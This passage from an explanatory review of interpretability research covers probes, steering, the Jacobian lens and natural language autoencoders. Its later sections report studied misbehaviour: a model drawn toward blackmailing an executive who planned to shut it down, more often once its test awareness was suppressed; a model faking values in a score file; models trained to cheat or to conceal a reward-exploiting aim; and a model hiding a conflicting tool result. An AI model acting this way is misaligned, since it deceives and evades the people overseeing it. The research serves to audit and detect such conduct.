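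| Property | Probe's accuracy | Word prediction before | After deleting the property | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes could read both properties well, but deleting phrase boundaries did not reduce accuracy. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could read a property had almost no relation to how much the model depended on it. The result for phrase boundaries held only when BERT could see the word. When the researchers hid the word, deleting phrase boundaries reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, slightly more than random deletion did.

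The method removes only what linear probes can find, so the same information may remain in the model in another form. It can also remove too much. Deleting grammatical relations between words meant deleting 738 directions, which cut word prediction accuracy to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions also cut it to 12%.

Patching is the other main test of whether a model uses the information it holds. Ma and Rui found through patching that most models they tested do not use the rhyme information at the line break.

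### The next word or the final answer

A model that compares several candidates writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes a name, its activations must contain enough information to produce that name, so a researcher who reads the name with a probe could mistake it for the model's decision.

To distinguish the next candidate a model would name from its final answer, Han and colleagues trained a probe to predict each from the same activations. They used puzzles in which several candidates play the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Their main test used Qwen3.5-4B, which solved nearly 99% of the puzzles with written reasoning. They looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in 353 solutions where it had not yet named the right one.

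The two probes need different baselines. With K candidates, guessing the final answer succeeds 1/K of the time. The next candidate named is always a wrong one in this test, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The "emission gap" subtracts each baseline:

gap = [accuracy for next name − average of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − average of 1/K]

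For Qwen3.5-4B this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

With the probes, the next name to appear was almost perfectly readable, but the final answer was hardly readable at all. The gap was 0.575 for Llama 3.1 8B. It also appeared before Qwen's last layer, where the activation has to predict the next token. The next name was already readable at layer 20 of 32, while the final answer wasn't clearly readable at any layer tested.

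The final answer became readable only as the model was about to write it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was right 18% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy was 39% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 39% two tokens after. A lasting decision should still be readable after the model has written it, so the fall suggests that the probe was mostly detecting the word about to be written. But the model could have stored the decision at an earlier token, where a probe that reads only one token would miss it.

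To check that the probe could detect an answer, Han and colleagues added artificial answer signals to the activations. Signals at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy for the final answer from 22% to 32%. The probe could therefore detect that kind of signal, but the model might represent its answer differently.

They also replaced the activation just before one candidate's name with the activation just before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, compared with 9% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about as often as without any intervention. Naming a candidate and choosing it therefore seem to be largely separate. The test was exploratory, though, and the change in naming is unsurprising, because the activation just before a name has to contain what the model needs to write it.

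Another model gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason about multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and applied an attention probe to all the reasoning so far. On 467 questions, the probe's accuracy was 63 percentage points above the baseline for the final answer and 23 points above the baseline for the next option the model would mention. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option by letter, with accuracy 40 points above the baseline.

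On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it wasn't just solving the questions. The comparison between the two probes is less reliable, because the next option is harder to predict: it keeps changing during a response, while the final answer stays the same.

Han and colleagues could not establish why the result reversed, because the model, the task, the type of probe and the positions all differed. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but the probes for the next candidate failed to train properly on the puzzles. They also could not show whether either signal causes the final answer. To check their steering method, they pushed the model towards a different candidate just before it answered. None of the 400 answers changed, so they drew no conclusion from the steering. Even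 the strong signal in Qwen3-8B therefore doesn't show when that model decided on its answer.

These findings do not rule out that the early answers Boppana and colleagues could read in large reasoning models were decisions. Their questions also had lettered options, and Han and colleagues note that models rarely write the answer's letter before the conclusion in such settings. The next word is therefore less likely to explain those early answers than it is to explain readable answers in puzzles full of names.

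### What a flipped answer proves

If steering a model along a probe's direction changes its answer, that direction must have some influence. But the change doesn't prove that the original answer was settled, because a strong push can create a tendency that wasn't there before. Even a model with no preference between "yes" and "no" would answer "yes" after a hard enough push towards "yes".

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how unnatural such steering can be. They gave a Llama model examples of English words with shuffled Spanish translations, so that "dog" might be paired with "gato". Steering with an average taken from correctly paired examples made the model favour the right translation. A Qwen model did a similar task, turning present-tense verbs into the past tense.

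The researchers compared the steering with the change that correct examples naturally produce at the same layer and position. They scored each intervention by how far it moved the model towards the right answer, with 100% for replacing the activation at that layer and every later one:

| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Usual steering | 82% | 54% |
| Steering reduced to the natural size | 2% | 1% |
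| Natural activation inserted at that layer only | −2% | 1% |

The usual steering vector was 26 times as large as the typical natural change in Llama and 77 times as large in Qwen, so steering worked without recreating the state the model normally reaches. In Qwen, several other directions derived from task examples worked at least as well at the same size, although a random direction did much worse. Shih and colleagues chose these two settings because steering was effective in them and tested only one layer and position in each, so other cases may be less extreme.

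*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally. Successful steering identifies a "control handle" on a behaviour, which is weaker than showing that the model itself represents and uses the concept. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a direction can influence a behaviour without being specific to it.

Shih and colleagues also describe a more demanding test, which checks whether later steps build on the changed state. They trained models to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included one bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the activations, left the written text alone, and let the model make the next move. In two versions of the task, the model applied the move to the altered bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with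 about 2% after similar edits in random directions. When they changed the move, the result changed to match.

Pushing the model towards a fixed answer couldn't produce that pattern, because the right result depended on both the altered bit and the next move. An equivalent test for a tool choice would be to replace the chosen tool in the activations and check whether the model then fills in the details the new tool needs.

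### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can also test whether activations from written reasoning contain an answer that the model can use in another prompt. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve school maths problems with written reasoning. They then used a second prompt that asked for only the answer, and inserted activations from the reasoning at the end of it, one at a time. The model solved 84.6% of the problems with written reasoning and 8.7% with the second prompt alone. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one insertion led to the correct answer.

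The 99.5% is high partly because the researchers tried every token of the reasoning at about half of the layers, or thousands of attempts per problem. When they replaced the activations that had worked with random ones of the same size, 20.7% still led to the correct answer. Many successful insertions also made the model start reasoning again instead of answering at once. Activations from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often (34%) than those from the last quarter (22%). If the activations had mainly carried a finished answer, the later ones should have worked better.

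A follow-up by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, covers 25 tasks. For each question, they sorted the reasoning activations by whether inserting them gave the correct answer, averaged each group, and computed

d = μ(correct) − 0.5 μ(incorrect)

They then turned the last activation of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, keeping its length the same. Average accuracy rose sharply:

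| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with d | Written reasoning | Tokens with d | Tokens with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 85% | 69% | 19 | 197 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 86% | 77% | 19 | 245 |

A probe also distinguished the two groups of activations, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama. Insertions from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so the probe might only have learned to recognise position. To check this, Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task, shuffling the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the shuffled labels scored 0.55, so position explains little of the result.

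The accuracy gains are much weaker evidence that the model already had the answers, because the researchers needed the correct answer to build d. When the answer to a true-or-false question is "true", the "correct" group consists of the activations that make the model say "true", so their average may simply push it to say "true". On one set of true-or-false logic questions, d raised Llama's accuracy from 58% to 100%. The average of the "incorrect" group lowered it to 7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so that average must be pushing the model towards the wrong answer.

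This explanation works less well for arithmetic, where the model usually wrote out a short calculation after the change. On the school maths problems, d raised Llama's accuracy from 9% to 86% and cut its average output from 179 tokens to 39. d seems to start an efficient calculation that the model still has to carry out.

Averaging d over all the questions in a task removed the benefit, leaving overall accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen. Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to predict d from the direct-answer prompt's activation alone, but this did not improve accuracy either. The experiments show that activations from reasoning can be used to produce correct answers efficiently, but not that the model had settled on those answers before it reasoned.

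### What would make a state an intention?

In an influential account from the 1980s, the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished intentions from wishes and leanings. On his account, an intention controls what a person does, tends to stay in place unless there is reason to reconsider it, and leads the person to work out how to achieve it. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday looks for tickets and turns down invitations for that day, while someone who would merely like to go may do neither.

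A state in a language model resembles an intention if it persists through the response, resists contrary input, and guides the intermediate steps towards its goal. All of these features can be tested without assuming that the model has experiences.

A probe reading that stays the same from the start of a response to the end is, alone, weak evidence of a decision, because the prompt remains available throughout and the probe may keep detecting the same feature of it. An early signal may also be only a leaning. In Schurger and colleagues' account of the readiness potential, brain activity builds up before a movement without an early decision to move.

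A test of resistance has to consider why the answer changed, because a sensible person gives up a plan when given a good reason. A model that changes its answer after finding a real mistake may have decided and then reconsidered. A change after an irrelevant remark or a poor argument is stronger evidence that the model had not decided. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, inserted misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the early answers about anachronisms, so those answers were not firm by this test.

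Guidance is the sign of a decision least likely to appear without one. If a goal guides the steps leading up to it, changing the goal should change those steps to match. When researchers added "green" or "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the beginnings of its lines changed to suit the new goal.

There is also a direct way to measure how settled an answer is. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) restarts a model many times from the same point in its reasoning and records how often it reaches the correct answer. Some attempts remain recoverable until one particular step, after which every continuation fails. Counting how often the model reaches the same answer, right or wrong, turns this into a measure of commitment:

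stability = (continuations that end in the most common answer) / (all continuations)

If 48 of 50 continuations end in option B, stability is 0.96. But high stability alone doesn't show that the model has already decided. A model asked for 17 × 24 might reach 408 in all 50 continuations, even when they start before it has calculated anything. The outcome is predictable because the model is good at multiplication, and the model need not represent 408 internally yet.

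### A graded standard

These tests suggest four grades of evidence, each of which adds to the one before:

| Grade | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe predicts the model's eventual choice in new cases | Compare it with control tasks and with guessing the most common choice |
| Specific | The signal concerns that choice, and not just the prompt, the next word or the correct answer | Add a text-only baseline and a probe for the next word, and check cases where the model is wrong |
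| Used | Changing the signal changes the choice, and later steps follow the new value | Remove or patch it, keep the change to a natural size, and compare with random changes |
| Settled | The choice rarely changes from that point on | Restart the model many times, and add irrelevant or misleading input |

Only a state that meets all four clearly counts as a decision. "Settled" is a matter of degree, since people also revise their decisions, so reporting how stable the state is would be more informative than picking a cut-off.

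Few results meet that standard. The final answer in Qwen3-8B's reasoning is readable, and the model's mistakes suggest that the signal is specific, but nobody has shown that the model uses it. The early tool choices that Esakkiraja and colleagues found are also readable, and steering gives some evidence that the model uses them, but no text-only baseline shows that the signal is specific. The evidence of use is stronger for Haiku's "rabbit", because suppressing it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. We don't know whether "rabbit" was settled, because nobody has reported how often the model would produce it when continuing from the line break.

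Some purposes don't need all four grades. A developer who wants to save money by stopping a model's reasoning early needs only an answer that is readable and unlikely to change, whether or not the model uses the signal the probe detects. The claim that written reasoning merely justifies an earlier choice holds only if the choice was already in the model, it caused the answer, and the reasoning had no real chance of changing it.

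## Which unspoken states can a model put into words?

A probe can find information in a model that the model may be unable to report. Psychologists, by contrast, learn about the feeling of knowing by asking people. To compare what probes find with this feeling, researchers need to know which internal states a model could describe if asked.

Global workspace theory aims to explain which mental states people can put into words. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux later worked out how neurons could implement it. In this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work, such as parsing a sentence or keeping the body upright, in parallel and outside awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other systems. The person can then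 report that information, hold it in mind and reason with it.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a counterpart in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They developed a method for finding what a model is ready to put into words, then tested whether the same information is available for other purposes. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

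### Finding what a model is ready to say

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, estimates how a small change to an activation would affect what the model may write from then on. For each layer l, it computes

J(l) = average of ∂x(j, L) / ∂x(i, l)

Here x(i, l) is the activation at position i after layer l, and L is the last layer. The average covers every position i, every position j from i onwards, and 1,000 sample texts. Each entry of J(l) is the average effect that a small change in one number at layer l has on one number at the last layer. The lens then uses J(l) in place of all the remaining layers:

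scores = W · norm(J(l) x)

The logit lens is the same calculation without J(l).

Unlike a prediction of the next word, the J-lens includes effects on later words, and it averages over many texts, which removes effects that depend on one context. It therefore measures the model's general readiness to say a word, whether or not the current text calls for it. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's output, showed "red" almost throughout. The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token and the best at finding unwritten steps.

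Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. There are more tokens than numbers in an activation, so a large enough mixture of directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only the part of an activation that a few directions, usually no more than 25, can reproduce. They call this part the J-space.

### Reporting and silent reasoning

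When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the J-lens just before the model answered "Soccer". They then replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equal amount of "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby".

Some of this effect is built into the method, which selects directions that make a model say particular words. The researchers therefore ran a more informative test of whether other information about the same concept works equally well. They derived each concept's representation by averaging activations, without using the J-lens. They then split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

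They did the same with questions that have an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These are the success rates for both tests:

| What the researchers swapped | New item among the top five reports | New answer ranked first in two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
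| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concepts' variance in the first test and about 10% to 15% in the second, but it produced most of the effect.

Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal to find the answer. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained some of "eight", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

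The J-lens also detected a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", "fight" was present at the start of the second line, which the model ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed to suit it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning requires, though this example shows an effect only on that one word.

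### Holding a thought and putting it to use

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Sonnet 4.5 can keep one thing in mind while doing another, as people can. They asked it to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" was the top J-lens word at several layers. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

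This is weaker evidence of deliberate control than it seems. Just mentioning a concept in the prompt brought it into the J-space almost as often as asking the model to focus on it, and telling the model not to think about it made little difference. The concept did appear less often when the prompt called it irrelevant to the task, so the models have some control.

A workspace should also make one piece of information available to many processes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials about countries but in none of the 48 about numbers. Number words were only weakly present in the J-space before the swaps. The model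 may handle small numbers outside it, or the J-lens may not capture how the model represents them.

### What runs without the J-space

The theory predicts that routine processing shouldn't need the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect when a French sentence interrupted the text. Results for seven other passages were similar.

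In another test, the model continued passages with lines of about the same length. It broke its own lines in roughly the right places, so it must have been tracking their length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines.

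The researchers then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers, except those for words the model was likely to write next. Even the heaviest removal hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, judging sentiment or finding answers in a passage. Performance fell to nearly zero on two-step reasoning, and to well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on translation, summarising and open-ended trivia. It fell less on school maths problems when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

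Multiple-choice and open-ended questions differ much as recognition and recall do, but the two kinds of question also differ in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

Removing part of the J-space also made Claude's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical. It did the same to Claude's descriptions of other people's feelings, so this result isn't evidence that the self-descriptions report real experiences.

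### Layers and capacity

J-lens readings mean little in roughly the first third of the network. They become coherent about 38% of the way through the layers, and after about 92% they mostly show the next token. Between these points, about 25 J-lens directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variance in the activations.

Later parts of the network respond unusually strongly to these directions. Feed-forward blocks amplify them up to about ten times as much as random directions, which fits the idea of a broadcast. But the J-lens may miss earlier parts of a workspace, so one could begin before the 38% mark.

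### What the neuroscientists accept and what they miss

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They accept that the J-space, like the human workspace, is reportable, selective and widely connected, and supports deliberate reasoning while routine processes run elsewhere. In their view, it makes selected information available throughout the system, which is one of two requirements for a conscious machine. They see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring.

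They also found important features missing. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and all at once, which they call "ignition", and the first draft they read hadn't shown this. Twenty-five active concepts also seemed too many, since most estimates for human working memory are three or four. Gurnee and colleagues added several experiments while the two groups were still exchanging drafts:

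- To look for ignition, they blended the input representations of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by the blend. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about the 38% mark, the activation was usually close to one country or the other, and it switched sharply as the proportions changed.
- To measure capacity, they had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were in the J-space at once, counting all its layers, and only one or two at any single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few, including many the model hadn't read yet. Many active words can therefore amount to one theme.
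- To test conscious control, they adapted a task in which people must avoid an obvious response. A sentence mentioned croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country that it did not describe. Removing "France" from the early J-space layers made the model wrongly answer "France" about five times as often, but it could still name France when asked to.

Dehaene and Naccache welcome these results but think it is still unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of the human workspace. Claude is a transformer, so it lacks the loops of activity that sustain the brain's workspace, although its successive layers and the text it writes may partly make up for this. It also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

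In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Patrick Butlin and colleagues question whether the J-space is one connected system. They accept that some representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but suggest that these might become available through separate mechanisms. The J-lens selects directions with strong effects on later text, so the directions' wide influence could partly reflect this selection.

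In the same collection, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes repeating some of the tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps shifted the model's reports weakly in the expected direction. Tests with foreign languages and misspelt words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. With two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the middle step, so the experiment didn't show that the model used that step. Nanda thinks experimental errors or the model's weaker abilities could explain the failures, and is persuaded that models have some kind of working memory.

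### What the J-lens found in safety tests

If reasoning passes through the J-space, the J-lens might reveal thoughts that a model leaves out of its text. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on a test in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, words such as "leverage" and "survival" appeared in the J-lens. So did "fake" and "fictional", which are signs of evaluation awareness.

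The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that recognising the test was one cause of the model's good behaviour, though it usually still refused on ethical grounds. Nanda is more cautious, because the removal may only have stopped the model from writing that this was a test, and that would itself affect what it did next.

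The J-lens also picked up several other unstated reactions:

- Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and left them out of its reply without explanation. While it was reading them, "fake" and "injection" were active, which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it.
- Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score, but edited the score file instead. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.
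- When the researchers started Sonnet 4.5's reply with a choice it had previously rejected, "BUT" appeared strongly. In 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for that choice anyway.

Two models with known faults provided a better check. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. As it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "fraud" appeared, though they were almost absent from a comparison model. The other had a hidden aim of pleasing the reward models that score responses during training. "Reward" and "bias" appeared even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?", but neither word appeared with the logit lens.

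The J-lens can therefore suggest what to investigate, but it can't rule out hidden intentions. It reads single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black". Well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space, as line breaking does.

The researchers also reasoned that if a model thinks with things it might say, training it to say something different about its conduct should change the conduct. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on ethical principles. In a test where an agent had fabricated a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 (0 means openly admitting the fabrication), although nobody asked it to reflect. Removing directions for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22.

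### Asking a model what it notices

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced a more direct test of self-report in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. It made no false reports in 100 trials without an added concept.

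In a later version by Gurnee and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 named the added concept in most trials. But they started the model's reply with a claim that it had noticed something, so it only had to say what. When no concept was added, its most likely answer was "elephant". Because the claim was supplied, the higher success rate doesn't show that the model had become better at detecting an added concept, and the test can't measure how often it would falsely claim to notice one.

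The newer experiment does show how the concept reaches the report. The researchers added "lightning" while the model was reading the question, and the model wrote the word only when naming the thought, so the addition hadn't simply made it likely to write "lightning" everywhere. Adding just the J-space part of a concept worked nearly as well as adding the J-lens directions, while adding the rest of the concept produced few reports even at several times the strength. Disabling the 1% of attention heads best suited to carrying J-space information between positions cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads did not reduce it.

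Being able to report a concept is different from knowing how one reached an answer. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier evidence that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They compare this to choice blindness, in which people explain choices they never made.

### Ready for report, or only readable

These experiments distinguish what a model can report from what an outsider can read from its activations. In one, a probe easily detected that a sentence was in the past tense, but "past" ranked far down in the J-lens. The model was using the tense to predict the next word without having the label ready to report. "Past" did appear in the J-lens when the model was asked when the events took place. If a fact is in the weights but a question fails to activate it, the activations may contain nothing for the model to report or a probe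 to detect.

The distinction may explain why, in the trivia experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, a probe predicted whether a model would answer correctly much better than the model's stated confidence did. The probe may be able to read a signal that isn't in a form the model can report. If so, the signal differs from a person's feeling of knowing, which the person can report even when they can't recall the answer.

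Dehaene and Naccache call for tests of whether the J-space contains a model's confidence and the boundary between what it knows and what it doesn't. The closest result so far comes from telling Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway, along with "damn" in 82% of trials and words for failure in 93%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. This looks like self-monitoring, but Gurnee and colleagues haven't shown that the failure caused these words. They could be a response to the instruction alone.

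To test the feeling of knowing, researchers would need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. They could split the direction that predicts correct answers into its J-space part and the remainder, then change each part separately. If the model's stated confidence changed only with the J-space part, the remainder would contain information about its knowledge that the model can't report. The result might depend on how they ask the model, since asking about line length was enough to bring line length into the J-space.

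## What unstated thoughts have audits of models found?

Before Anthropic releases a model, its researchers audit it by looking for unwanted behaviour and trying to explain it. They often start with an odd transcript and only a vague idea of the cause, so they don't yet know what a probe should detect. They can use the Jacobian lens without deciding that first, but it shows only single words. For audits of its 2026 models, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in a few short paragraphs without needing a question about it.

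### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z, of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads the description without seeing h and turns it into an activation, R(z).
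3. Training adjusts both copies to bring R(z) closer to h.

If a description is good enough to rebuild the activation from, it should contain much of the information that was there. The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and minimise the rebuilding error

L = average of |h − R(z)|²

They report the result as the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − L / (average of |h − m|²)

Here m is the average activation, so an NLA that always produced the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error was 0.15, the NLA would score 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

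A description can be false, or even unreadable, and still be enough to rebuild an activation. In early experiments, some NLAs' text gradually became garbled while their scores kept rising. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. This training alone gave a share of 0.3 to 0.4.

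The finished NLAs show little sign of a private code, since rewording a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French did little to reduce the accuracy of the activation rebuilt from it. But Opus 4.5's summaries may have biased the descriptions, so when one reads like inner speech, some of that style could come from Opus 4.5's idea of how a model thinks.

### Editing a description

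To test whether descriptions capture something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the carrot couplet. At the line break, the description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. The difference between the two gives a steering direction:

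Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

They added it to the real activation at the line break only:

h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The researchers put the success rate at about 50%, and some lines made no sense, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the researchers could use the layer already known to matter for the rhyme. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may therefore have been applied to the wrong layer.

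The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering could simply have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and steered at a single token of the prompt. This produced odd answers more often than random steering of the same kind did. The edit added nothing about odd numbers, so the effect seems to have come from what the model represented about the reward. However, small changes to the prompt altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the behaviour didn't seem to recur when the researchers used Anthropic's public service.

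### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

Individual statements in a description are often false. One description of the carrot couplet included the line "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked descriptions against the original texts and found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about details. For a text on Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a specific source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Auditors therefore look for repeated themes and then seek other evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked only claims about the text, so claims about what the model thinks could be wrong more or less often.

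Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, each with a different reply language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

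The model seemed fixated on what the user's native language "really" was, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response untranslated. They searched the training data and found such examples, which is strong support because it doesn't depend on the NLA.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only as the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

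Tracing the features behind the answer led to a similar conclusion. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and it influenced the answer more than a feature for the tool's 92 did. This supports the claim that the model had an early answer and used it. It gives less support to the claim of deception, for which the only evidence is the descriptions and their timing.

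### A model with a hidden aim

Auditing a model with a known fault is a fairer test because researchers can tell whether the audit succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit errors in reward models. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 such errors, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and hide why it did so.

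A Claude model acting as an auditor had to discover that the target model knew its habits exploited reward models. Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for looking inside the model. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of the chocolate as an instance of "known reward model biases".

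The NLA's training text didn't include the Oxford documents, but both of its parts started as copies of the misaligned model, so they had the same knowledge in their weights. The verbalizer might have reported that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation, a problem Li and colleagues demonstrated in earlier readers. The activations seem to have mattered, though, since NLAs that read a later layer often mentioned particular biases but didn't mention reward models. The source may not matter much to an auditor, since either way the NLA reveals something the target had learned. It matters more for claims about what the target was thinking as it wrote the recipe.

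NLAs also didn't help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits. When auditors could search just the early training data, which contained the fake documents, searching worked well and an NLA added nothing.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In October 2025, Anthropic chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempt a model to commit blackmail and other crimes. The company explained that the model often wrote that it suspected a test, and that it probably had many suspicions it didn't write down (quoted in Willison, 2025).

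Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to measure Opus 4.6's unvoiced suspicions that it was being tested. Describing every token would have taken too much computation, so they described 50 random tokens from each response. They counted the whole transcript as aware if another model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

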